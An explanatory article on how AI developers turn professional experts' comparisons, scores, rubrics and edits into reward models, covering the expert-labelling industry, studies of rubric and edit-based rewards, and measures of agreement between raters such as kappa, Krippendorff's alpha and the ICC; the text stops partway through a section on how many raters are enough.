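# Reward models learned from professional experts: how reliable the raters are and what is assumed about their ethics

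## From expert judgements to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to give a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical or legal question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Trained on a limited number of these judgements, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At first most raters were general crowd workers. By 2026 AI companies were also paying doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers for their judgements, often at around $100 an hour.

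### From a choice to a score

Suppose a parent asks an AI system whether a four-year-old who has had a fever for two days needs a doctor. The system produces two answers. Answer A lists the signs that call for urgent care and advises a visit if the fever continues. Answer B tells the parent to drive to the emergency department now. A paediatrician reads both and picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), the rater decides which answer is "more accurate or preferable", though accuracy and preference are different criteria. The paper treats the choice as probabilistic because human judgement is uncertain.

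To get from choices to scores, developers usually turn to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It suits any series of contests between pairs, such as a chess league. Give each player a positive strength; the chance that one player beats another is then that player's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual next step, which is to write each strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a score, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. The Bradley–Terry model then reads:

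P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If the reward model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 2, d is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model's scores mean nothing until the developer trains it on the stored comparisons, adjusting it to make the raters' choices more probable under the formula. Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies to tutors' replies to pupils' errors. A choice that the model considered improbable moves the scores further than one it considered likely. With d at 1, a paediatrician who picks A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and one who picks B narrows it with a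 force of 0.73. If a hundred paediatricians judged this pair and 73 of them picked A, the total forces in each direction would cancel, and the gap would settle at about 1.

In practice no developer asks a hundred paediatricians about every pair, so the reward model has to generalise. It can do so because it is a language model with a small addition. An ordinary language model converts a text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. To make a reward model, the developer adds a layer that turns the last of those lists into a single score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preference data, built such a model on Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, while the maths-tutoring work started from models with as few as half a billion parameters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also trained a newer type, the generative reward model, which writes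 a critique of the answer before scoring it.

Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes the reward model as a proxy and recommends judging it by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training and by how the chatbot behaves afterwards. The formula also suits this use less well than its popularity suggests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the usual applications assume many randomised matches among the same players, whereas AI developers have a few scattered comparisons over an enormous number of possible answers. The theoretical case for using the formula under those conditions, it adds, had received little attention.

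The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the chatbot as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the chatbot can drift into strange text that happens to score well. No human takes part in this loop. The paediatrician's preference for A affects the finished system only through the scores, which influence answers about rashes and coughs that she never saw.

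### Why developers turned to professionals

The early judgements came mostly from generalists. According to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), ChatGPT owes its fluency to thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote example replies and scored the chatbot's best ones. More than a year before the article appeared, people in the industry had begun to worry that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on such scores had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for real work.

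This is roughly what one would expect from the method. A rater without medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite, but not whether the dose is right, so a reward model fitted to that rater's choices will give higher scores to clear, polite answers.

Software was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, and models improved there by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies set out to create one, at a cost of billions of dollars, by having professionals write down what counts as good work in their field. These lists of criteria are called rubrics, and by 2026 they were a main product of the trade, along with simple choices between two answers. Alex Ratner, chief executive of the data firm Snorkel AI, similarly said in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued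 at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* that developers had moved past simple labelling and wanted harder data with more at stake. He was using that claim to raise money at the time, but his firm says its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, which suggests that customers agreed with him.

### The trade in late 2026

AI companies mostly reach these professionals through intermediaries. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as the firms recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Snorkel, Handshake and Micro1 compete with them. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that the industry was worth at least $17 billion. This is unlikely to be the firms'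 combined value, since Meta's purchase implies that Scale AI alone was worth about $29 billion.

Mercor is the firm with the most public information. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match engineers with employers, and changed course when AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Published counts of its workforce differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Mercor claims over 5 million "domain experts"; CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, broadcast in October 2026, reported more than 100,000 freelancers; and 凤凰网 reports about 30,000 people at work in a given week. These figures are compatible if the largest one counts everyone who has signed up. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, and 2% of 5 million is 100,000.

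Mercor says that it pays out $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, repeats the figure. It can be checked independently against a financial document that the news site The Information obtained. According to a Chinese summary of that reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. At the June rate, that comes to $3.7 million a day, so the company's claim looks about right for the summer of 2026 but too high for the first half of the year as a whole.

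Average pay is less certain. One Mercor page gives $91 an hour and another more than $95. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish survey of Mercor's advertisements, found $111 on a third page and quotes the firm's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying around $125. According to the same survey, the average for all AI trainers is $31 in Mercor's compilation of salary data. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (November 2026) described specialised professionals as in demand at $100 an hour or more. The highest advertised rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint gives examples from other occupations.

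| Profession | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers generally | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Dermatologists | up to $250 | Mint |
| Emergency physicians | $100–200 | Mercor |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Poets | up to $150 | Mint |
| Video editors | up to $45 | Mint |

These are offered rates, and few people earn them full time. If Mercor divides $28 million a week among 30,000 people at $95 an hour, they work an average of about ten hours a week each. Fortune (2026) reports that some contractors work ten hours a week and others forty or more. It also reports that 80% of the 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 were based in the United States. CBS News spoke to more than a dozen current and former trainers, many of whom said the work came unpredictably or not at all.

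The experts' tasks vary. A music producer told CBS News that he might get two versions of the same lyric and give feedback on them, which is close to the standard pairwise comparison. Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks a model questions from her own practice, sometimes in a patient's words and sometimes in medical jargon. She steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Gold adds that Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric they write after consulting colleagues in their field.

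Larger projects split the work between teams. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, whose team of 40 writes assignments based on invented cases, such as a developmental history for a pupil who needs special support, with interview notes and a medical report. Another team reviews the AI system's answers. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours with real families. A copywriter on a different Mercor project told 凤凰网 that nobody had said whose model she was training and that her managers referred only to "the client".

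### What the method takes for granted

A developer who pays for such judgements and trains on them assumes that experts are consistent, that their consensus is correct, that they report honestly, and that their professional standards are the right ones to teach.

The Bradley–Terry model, in its usual form, assumes that judgements are consistent apart from chance. It has one score for each answer and no term for who judged it or when. If two cardiologists differ on principle, or one cardiologist chooses differently on Monday and on Friday, the model can treat the difference only as chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists what real labels reflect besides the quality of the answer: ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Foody ran into this when Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine,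 to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. The trouble, he told Gold, was that what people find funny varies from place to place. Such variation is expected in comedy, but how far it also occurs in medicine or law has to be measured.

Experts who agree perfectly can still be wrong. Training compares the reward model's predictions with the experts' choices, not with outcomes such as a patient's recovery or a court's ruling. If most of a profession makes the same mistake, the reward model will reproduce it, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons will still look excellent because those also come from members of that profession.

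Honesty matters because the developer sees a click or a grade and has to treat it as the expert's actual opinion. The expert works by the hour for an unnamed client, often under monitoring software, and may believe that the work will help to replace her. These conditions don't show that she misreports her opinion, but they give her things to consider besides the quality of the answer.

Even if experts were consistent, correct and candid, training on their judgements would still depend on an assumption about their standards. A lawyer learns to protect her client, and a banker learns what other bankers consider a good memo. When a developer trains on their judgements, those habits become part of what the AI system offers every user, including the client's opponent in a lawsuit.

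## What experts are asked for: comparisons, scores, rubrics and edits

When the paediatrician picked answer A over answer B, the developer learned only which she preferred. She may have thought both answers were poor, and she presumably had reasons that her choice did not record. To learn more, the developer can ask her for a score, a list of the criteria she applies, or a corrected version of the answer. Most of these take longer than picking an answer, and none captures everything she knows.

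### Comparisons

Comparisons suit skills that people recognise more easily than they describe. For example, fast-jet pilots can often tell which of two simulated flights shows better handling without being able to explain why, so Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, propose recording only the pilot's choice. Comparing also spares the expert from keeping a scale in mind. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite experiments in which people's relative judgements varied less than their absolute ones.

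The aircraft work uses a reward tree, a short hierarchy of yes-or-no rules that a person can read, whereas the usual reward model spreads what it learns from such choices across millions of parameters or more. Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021). An algorithm first fits a score to each flight with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then divides the flights into moments of about a second, each with 30 measurements such as altitude, roll and distance from another aircraft. Rules like "altitude below 50" sort the moments into groups. A group's reward is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. The algorithm keeps adding whichever rule most reduces the number of choices the tree predicts wrongly, then removes rules that contribute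 little.

Bewley and colleagues tested their method with a formula in place of an expert pilot, so that they could compare the tree with the right answer. From 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, they obtained trees with about 20 groups. They measured performance on a scale where random flying loses 100% and an autopilot given the formula loses nothing. Autopilots trained on the trees typically lost between 4% and 12%, depending on the task, while those trained on neural-network reward models lost almost nothing. Results held up until about one choice in five was wrong.

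In one task the autopilot had to chase another jet. The hidden formula rewarded keeping a distance of 20 and imposed a large penalty below an altitude of 50. One tree, with 17 groups, captured the altitude limit, but the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the comparisons depended on this difference. This is a general weakness of comparisons, because each one carries information about a criterion only when the two options differ on it, and the expert cannot add that both jets were too far back. The tree was also limited to 30 measurements that its designers chose with the help of engineers. If a real pilot attends to something outside that list, the tree cannot learn it from more comparisons.

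### Scores

When asked for a score, the expert sees one answer and rates it on a scale, often from 1 to 10. The simplest way to turn scores into a reward is to train a model to predict them by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the expert's score. If the paediatrician gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 6, the developer knows that both are usable, whereas a 3 and a 1 would mean that neither is. In either case, a comparison would record only that she preferred A.

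A score still leaves out the expert's reasons, and it depends on how she uses the scale. One doctor's 6 may be another's 8, so a reward model trained without rater identities cannot distinguish a low score due to a strict rater from one due to a bad answer. Some projects recover part of the reasoning by asking for separate scores, such as one for accuracy and another for clarity, but this helps only if the developer has chosen the right criteria.

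### Rubrics

A rubric reverses this arrangement, because the expert supplies the headings herself. She reads a question, writes the criteria that a good answer should meet, and gives each a weight. When the AI system in training answers the question, a second language model, the grader, checks the answer against the criteria one at a time. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In the notation of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

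reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The rubric and the grader together produce the reward, so there is no need to train a model on the expert's choices.

For the question about the four-year-old's fever, suppose the paediatrician writes three criteria. The answer should list the warning signs that call for urgent care (weight 5), say when to see a doctor if the fever continues (weight 3), and explain that the dose of fever medicine depends on how much the child weighs (weight 2). Answer A meets the first two and earns (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Another answer that meets the last two but omits the warning signs earns 0.5. With equal weights both would earn 0.67, and training would treat the missing warning signs as no worse than the missing dose.

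A score summed over several criteria has an advantage over a pass or fail. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the system answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the system learns nothing from that question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the system gets a question right one time in ten, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A summed score can still rank the failed answers. In their experiment, answers to the same question received different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward.

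Their experiment, at the investment firm Vanguard, also shows how little expert time a rubric can require. The task was rewriting users' questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites on a scale of 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found answered the question, and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the grader's scores against experts' grades before using those scores for training. The resulting system put the right document among the top three results up to 6% more often than systems trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The reward also included an automatic measure of search success, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rubric.

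*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, adds that rubrics can supplement automatic checks where those exist, as in mathematics. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran their main test in medicine, which mostly lacks such checks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with the best rubric method produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a language model's overall marks out of ten.

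In that test, language models wrote the training rubrics from reference answers. A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared model-written rubrics with physician-written ones, using about 3,500 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
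| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The gap of 1.1 points between the last two rows is too small to show that the language model writes better rubrics. But the similar scores do suggest that much of an expert's contribution can come from a good reference answer, which is an unfavorable result for a company that sells experts' work. Weights mattered less than the worked example implies. In another run, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The winning method was to show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark instead of using the sum.

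These scores are weaker evidence about the physicians' judgement than they seem. HealthBench grades answers by physicians' criteria, so training a model on the same kind of criteria prepares it for this particular test. The language model GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so any habit that it happens to score highly would be rewarded in both.

A rubric loses any part of the expert's judgement that she does not write down, and it can make the rest more rigid. One of Gunjal and colleagues' examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The reference answer calls about 150 units a prudent first dose, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. A physician could use her discretion to accept another cautious figure, but a grader that follows the rubric has to mark it wrong.

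Rubrics may also require more than experts provide. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. When physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians graded them, the answers met an average of 34% of the criteria. Eleven AI models met between 40% and 52% on the full set, but a language model did that grading, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the answering physicians were residents, and the researchers had removed the cases that were easiest for AI models. Still, physicians writing 30 criteria list everything a full answer might contain, including points they would leave out when answering a patient, so training a chatbot on the list encourages exhaustive answers. The criteria are also unweighted, so, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, they do not capture how serious an error is.

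### Edits

Experts can also be asked to edit a model's text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, argue that editing avoids a basic fault of comparisons, which force the rater to choose even when both options are bad. They hired 18 writers, most of whom had or were taking a master's degree in creative writing, to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by three AI models. The writers selected phrases, typed replacements and labelled each fault with one of seven categories, including cliché, needless explanation and overwrought prose. They then scored the original paragraph and their own version out of ten. They earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, so their hourly rate was roughly a third of the one Mercor advertises. Of their 8,035 edits, only ten needed a category outside the seven.

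Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on an enlarged version of this collection. They assumed that each edited paragraph was better than its original, so nobody had to make the comparisons. They also used the writers' scores as training data. A thousand edited paragraphs produced 4,000 training examples. The best reward model was fairly small and learned from both the comparisons and the scores.

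In a test on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections, the reward model agreed with the human preference 74.3% of the time, averaged across the collections. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 40.9%, worse than chance, mainly because it preferred AI writing to human writing. The reward model scored 99.8% on one collection that pairs AI text with human text, and without that collection its average falls to 68%. A commercial detector of AI text, which doesn't judge quality, scored 65.0% on the whole test, so the reward model probably learned partly to recognise a machine's style. On pairs in which people had written both texts, the reward model scored 67.3%, about the same as OpenAI's o1. On preferences from the general public, it scored 51.0%, close to chance. Those judgements may be noisier, or the public may like different writing from people with a degree in writing.

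A new group of nine professional writers tested the reward model more directly. For each of 100 AI drafts, the researchers generated 20 edited versions and had the reward model pick the best. The writers then ranked that pick against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The pick ranked best, averaging 1.58 against 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. When its scores for two texts differed by no more than half a point, a single writer agreed with it only 55% of the time, but agreement rose to 80% when the gap was more than three points. The reward model also detected partial improvements, although it had been trained only on unedited and fully edited versions. In a separate test, each further edit to a paragraph raised the median score by 0.2.

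An edit shows where a fault is and one way to fix it, but much of this information doesn't reach the reward model. That model was given whole paragraphs and scores, while a separate system learned to edit from the phrase-by-phrase changes. The writers also didn't explain their changes beyond choosing a category. Edits are limited by the existing draft, too. A writer can repair a tired metaphor, but if she would have written a different scene altogether, the corrected paragraph will not show it.

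### What happens when experts state their criteria

Rubrics depend on experts being able to state their criteria. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. The nine had scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, rating their technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage. Later they filled in a questionnaire about their professional background and how they decide on scores, and explained their scores for a few example proposals.

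The researchers then tried to make the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reproduce each expert's scores separately. In the simplest method, the model saw only the proposal and a description of the dimension. A second method added a few of the expert's scored proposals to the prompt. A third, fine-tuning, trained the model on such examples. The last method, model editing, changes selected parameters inside the model and is unrelated to the writers' edits above. Its developers designed it mainly to correct facts, but Lin and colleagues used it to insert an expert's scoring style, first using only the expert's background, then adding the stated criteria, and finally the explanations.

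The table gives the percentage of scores that the model matched exactly. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from model editing with background alone, and the averages are calculated from the nine rows.

| Expert | Proposal only | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Model editing, background | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
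| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 | −3.2 | −5.1 |

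The untrained model was much closer to some experts than to others. Fine-tuning had the best average, although model editing did slightly better for five of the nine experts. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one.

All these accuracies are low, partly because a prediction one point away from the expert's score counts as wrong, just as one four points away does. Across all predictions, model editing matched the expert's score 28% of the time and was one point off another 31% of the time. But 42% of predictions were off by two points or more, so near misses explain only part of the failure. The model is also small and was old by 2026, and Lin and colleagues tried no other.

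Accuracy also varied widely by dimension, from 36% on technical validity to 4% on innovativeness. The paper's explanation is that the easier dimensions can be judged from the proposal's text, while the harder ones need outside knowledge or a value judgement. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model did well on it, at 34%, yet the paper elsewhere lists it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge.

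Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in accuracy. The experts may rely on tacit knowledge, skill they use but can't put into words, so the stated criteria cover only part of what they do. Or the criteria may be rationalisations, since the questionnaire came after the scoring. Evidence for the second explanation comes from some proposals that the experts rescored about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. (The published percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores.) If an expert's standards shift, a description written later may fit the new standards better than the old scores.

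The second reading fits the result better, because a rationalisation can mislead and do harm. Tacit knowledge would explain why the criteria did not help, but an incomplete account of someone's standards should still be roughly right.

It is also possible that the method handled the extra text badly. Lin and colleagues tested the criteria only in model editing, never in the prompt or in fine-tuning. The writing study gives some reason to suspect the method. The writers had not recorded their reasons, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make them up, using a few explanations by professionals as examples. Adding these to the training data raised the score of one version of Llama 3.1 on the test of writing quality from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though they were rationalisations supplied afterwards by a different judge. However, that model was almost nine times the size of the one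 Lin and colleagues used.

The drop may be largely noise. The smallest test sets that fit the published percentages contain between 43 and 148 scores per expert. On sets of that size, six of the seven losses are one to three predictions each, and the seventh, expert G's, is eight. The result is good evidence that stated criteria don't automatically make a model resemble the expert who stated them, but weak evidence that they make it worse. It also can't show whether the missing part of the judgement is tacit.

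A cleaner test would collect the criteria before the scoring and put them in the prompt of a larger model. Developers don't have to wait for that test, because they can use a safeguard from the Vanguard procedure. The Vanguard experts gave reasons along with their grades, and the team checked that the rubric ranked answers as the experts had before using it as a reward. Many rubrics for judging whether a business idea is innovative might fail the same check, because innovativeness is harder to put into words than whether a set of retrieved documents answers a question.

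## How agreement between experts is measured

Lin and colleagues' experts repeated only 37.5% of their scores. Whether that is poor depends partly on how many scores would have matched by chance. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that correct for chance agreement, but these define it differently, and some count differences between raters that others ignore. The same ratings can therefore look reliable or very unreliable depending on which coefficient a paper uses.

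### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of pairs of experts who gave the same item the same rating. If three doctors rate an answer and one disagrees with the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is 33%.

In HealthBench, the collection of health conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used as a test, physicians marked whether AI answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians to a case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Of the marks, 77% were "met", and about 22% of pairs disagreed, so percent agreement was about 78%.

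To see how good that is, suppose that two physicians never read the answers and each marked "met" at random 77% of the time. Both would mark "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of cases and "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5%. They would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa measures how far the real physicians got from that level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

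Here it is (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.38.

Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Jacob Cohen's, from 1960, is for two raters who both judge every item, and it uses how often each rater gives each label. Joseph Fleiss's, from 1971, is for larger groups and pools everyone's labels, as the calculation above does. The choice matters when raters differ in leniency, because Cohen's formula accounts for that difference and Fleiss's does not. If one physician marks 85% of criteria as met and another 69%, their average is still 77%, but chance agreement under Cohen's formula falls to 63%. The same 78% agreement then gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.40.

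Both versions of kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose that 95% of two physicians' marks are "met" and that whenever one marks "not met", the other marks "met". They agree on 90% of cases, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. That is a harsh score for 90% agreement, although the physicians never both marked "not met". Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, faced a related problem when rating AI emotional support, because some of the behaviours they studied were uncommon. They asked first whether a behaviour was present and only then how strong it was. This keeps the zeros for absent behaviours from dominating the severity scores, but an ordinary kappa on the yes-or-no question can still fall sharply when one answer is rare.

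Another response is to define chance agreement without using the raters' labels. Randolph's kappa assumes that a rater who guesses would choose every category equally often, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) preferred it in *CQA-EVAL* for physicians who rated answers to patients' questions. A reasonable argument for it is that a physician who judges each answer on its merits isn't trying to mark 77% of them "met". But two raters who mark everything "met" without reading would also score highly. Randolph's kappa would be 0.56 instead of 0.38 on the HealthBench marks, and 0.80 instead of −0.05 in the example with 95% "met".

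### Scales with several grades

When two experts rate something on a scale from 1 to 5, unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them, so that a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a review of how researchers test AI agents, Caban (2026) classifies the use of unweighted kappa on such scales as an error.

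Klaus Krippendorff developed a more general coefficient, alpha, for studies in which trained readers sort texts into categories. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average gap between two ratings drawn at random from all raters and items. The researcher chooses how to measure the gap: as same or different for categories, as a squared difference for numbers, or as a distance in rank for ordered grades. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits HealthBench, where two to five physicians judged each case. Observed disagreement there is 0.22 and expected disagreement is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354, so alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.354 = 0.38, the same as the pooled kappa.

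### The intraclass correlation

Medical and psychological studies often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, for numerical scores. It divides the variation in a table of ratings into parts. Item variance arises because some answers get better ratings than others from everybody. Rater variance arises because some experts are stricter than others. The residual variance is everything else, such as one expert's dislike of an answer that her colleagues admire. For a single rater:

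ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

For the average of k raters, the unwanted parts shrink:

ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k)

The 2 means that the researcher treats the raters as a random sample from a larger group. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of surgical repairs to broken heels, used this version because its results were meant to apply to clinicians in general, not only the few who rated the scans. Reward models need the same generalisation, since a developer wants to know what cardiologists prefer but hires only some of them.

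Researchers can't observe these variances directly, so they estimate them from averages. *PsyAgent* (2026), which tests simulated personalities, gives the usual formula for the average of k raters:

ICC(2,k) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (MSC − MSE) / n)

Here n is the number of items, and MSR, MSC and MSE are mean squares, a standard measure of spread. MSR measures the spread between the items' average scores, MSC the spread between the raters' average scores, and MSE the remaining spread.

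Another version, ICC(3,1), leaves out rater variance. It measures consistency, meaning whether raters put the items in the same order with similar gaps, even if one rater is stricter than the others. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses it for a fixed panel of three raters. Leaving out differences in strictness can make the ICC much higher. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared language models' ratings of empathy and helpfulness with those of human experts. The consistency ICCs were between 0.73 and 0.91, but the ICCs that required the scores themselves to match were between 0.29 and 0.74.

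### How alpha can be negative when the ICC is positive

Suppose that one psychiatrist rates four answers 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another rates the same answers 2, 2, 2 and 3. They agree that the fourth answer is one point better than the others, and differ only in that the second psychiatrist rates every answer two points lower.

Consistency is perfect, so ICC(3,1) is 1. For ICC(2,1), the item variance is 0.25, the rater variance is 2 and the residual variance is zero, which gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 2) = 0.11. The difference in level between raters enlarges the denominator, which moves ICC(2,1) towards zero but can't make it negative.

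Alpha has no such floor. The two ratings of each answer differ by 2 points, so the observed disagreement, measured as the squared gap, is 4. The average squared gap between all possible pairs of the eight ratings is only 2.71, because many pairs come from the same psychiatrist, whose ratings are close together. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 2.71, or −0.47. The same eight ratings have given coefficients of 1, 0.11 and −0.47.

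The same thing happened on a larger scale in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated AI replies. Their ratings of whether the replies made the AI system's limits clear had an ICC(2,1) of 0.087 and an alpha of −0.203. The most lenient psychiatrist scored replies 1.69 points higher on average than the strictest. A difference in strictness is enough to explain the negative alpha, which Jafari and colleagues read as a sign that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists tended slightly to rank the replies in the same order.

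Alpha can also be negative when raters almost always agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters recorded what stage chatbots had reached in recognising that a user was delusional. Four of the chatbots never left the first stage, and alpha for these was negative even though the raters agreed about them more than about any others. Because nearly every rating was the same, expected disagreement was close to zero, and a few differing ratings were enough to push observed disagreement above it.

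### How many raters are enough

Averaging several experts' scores makes the result more reliable, because their individual quirks partly cancel. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the rule for this in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, then:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

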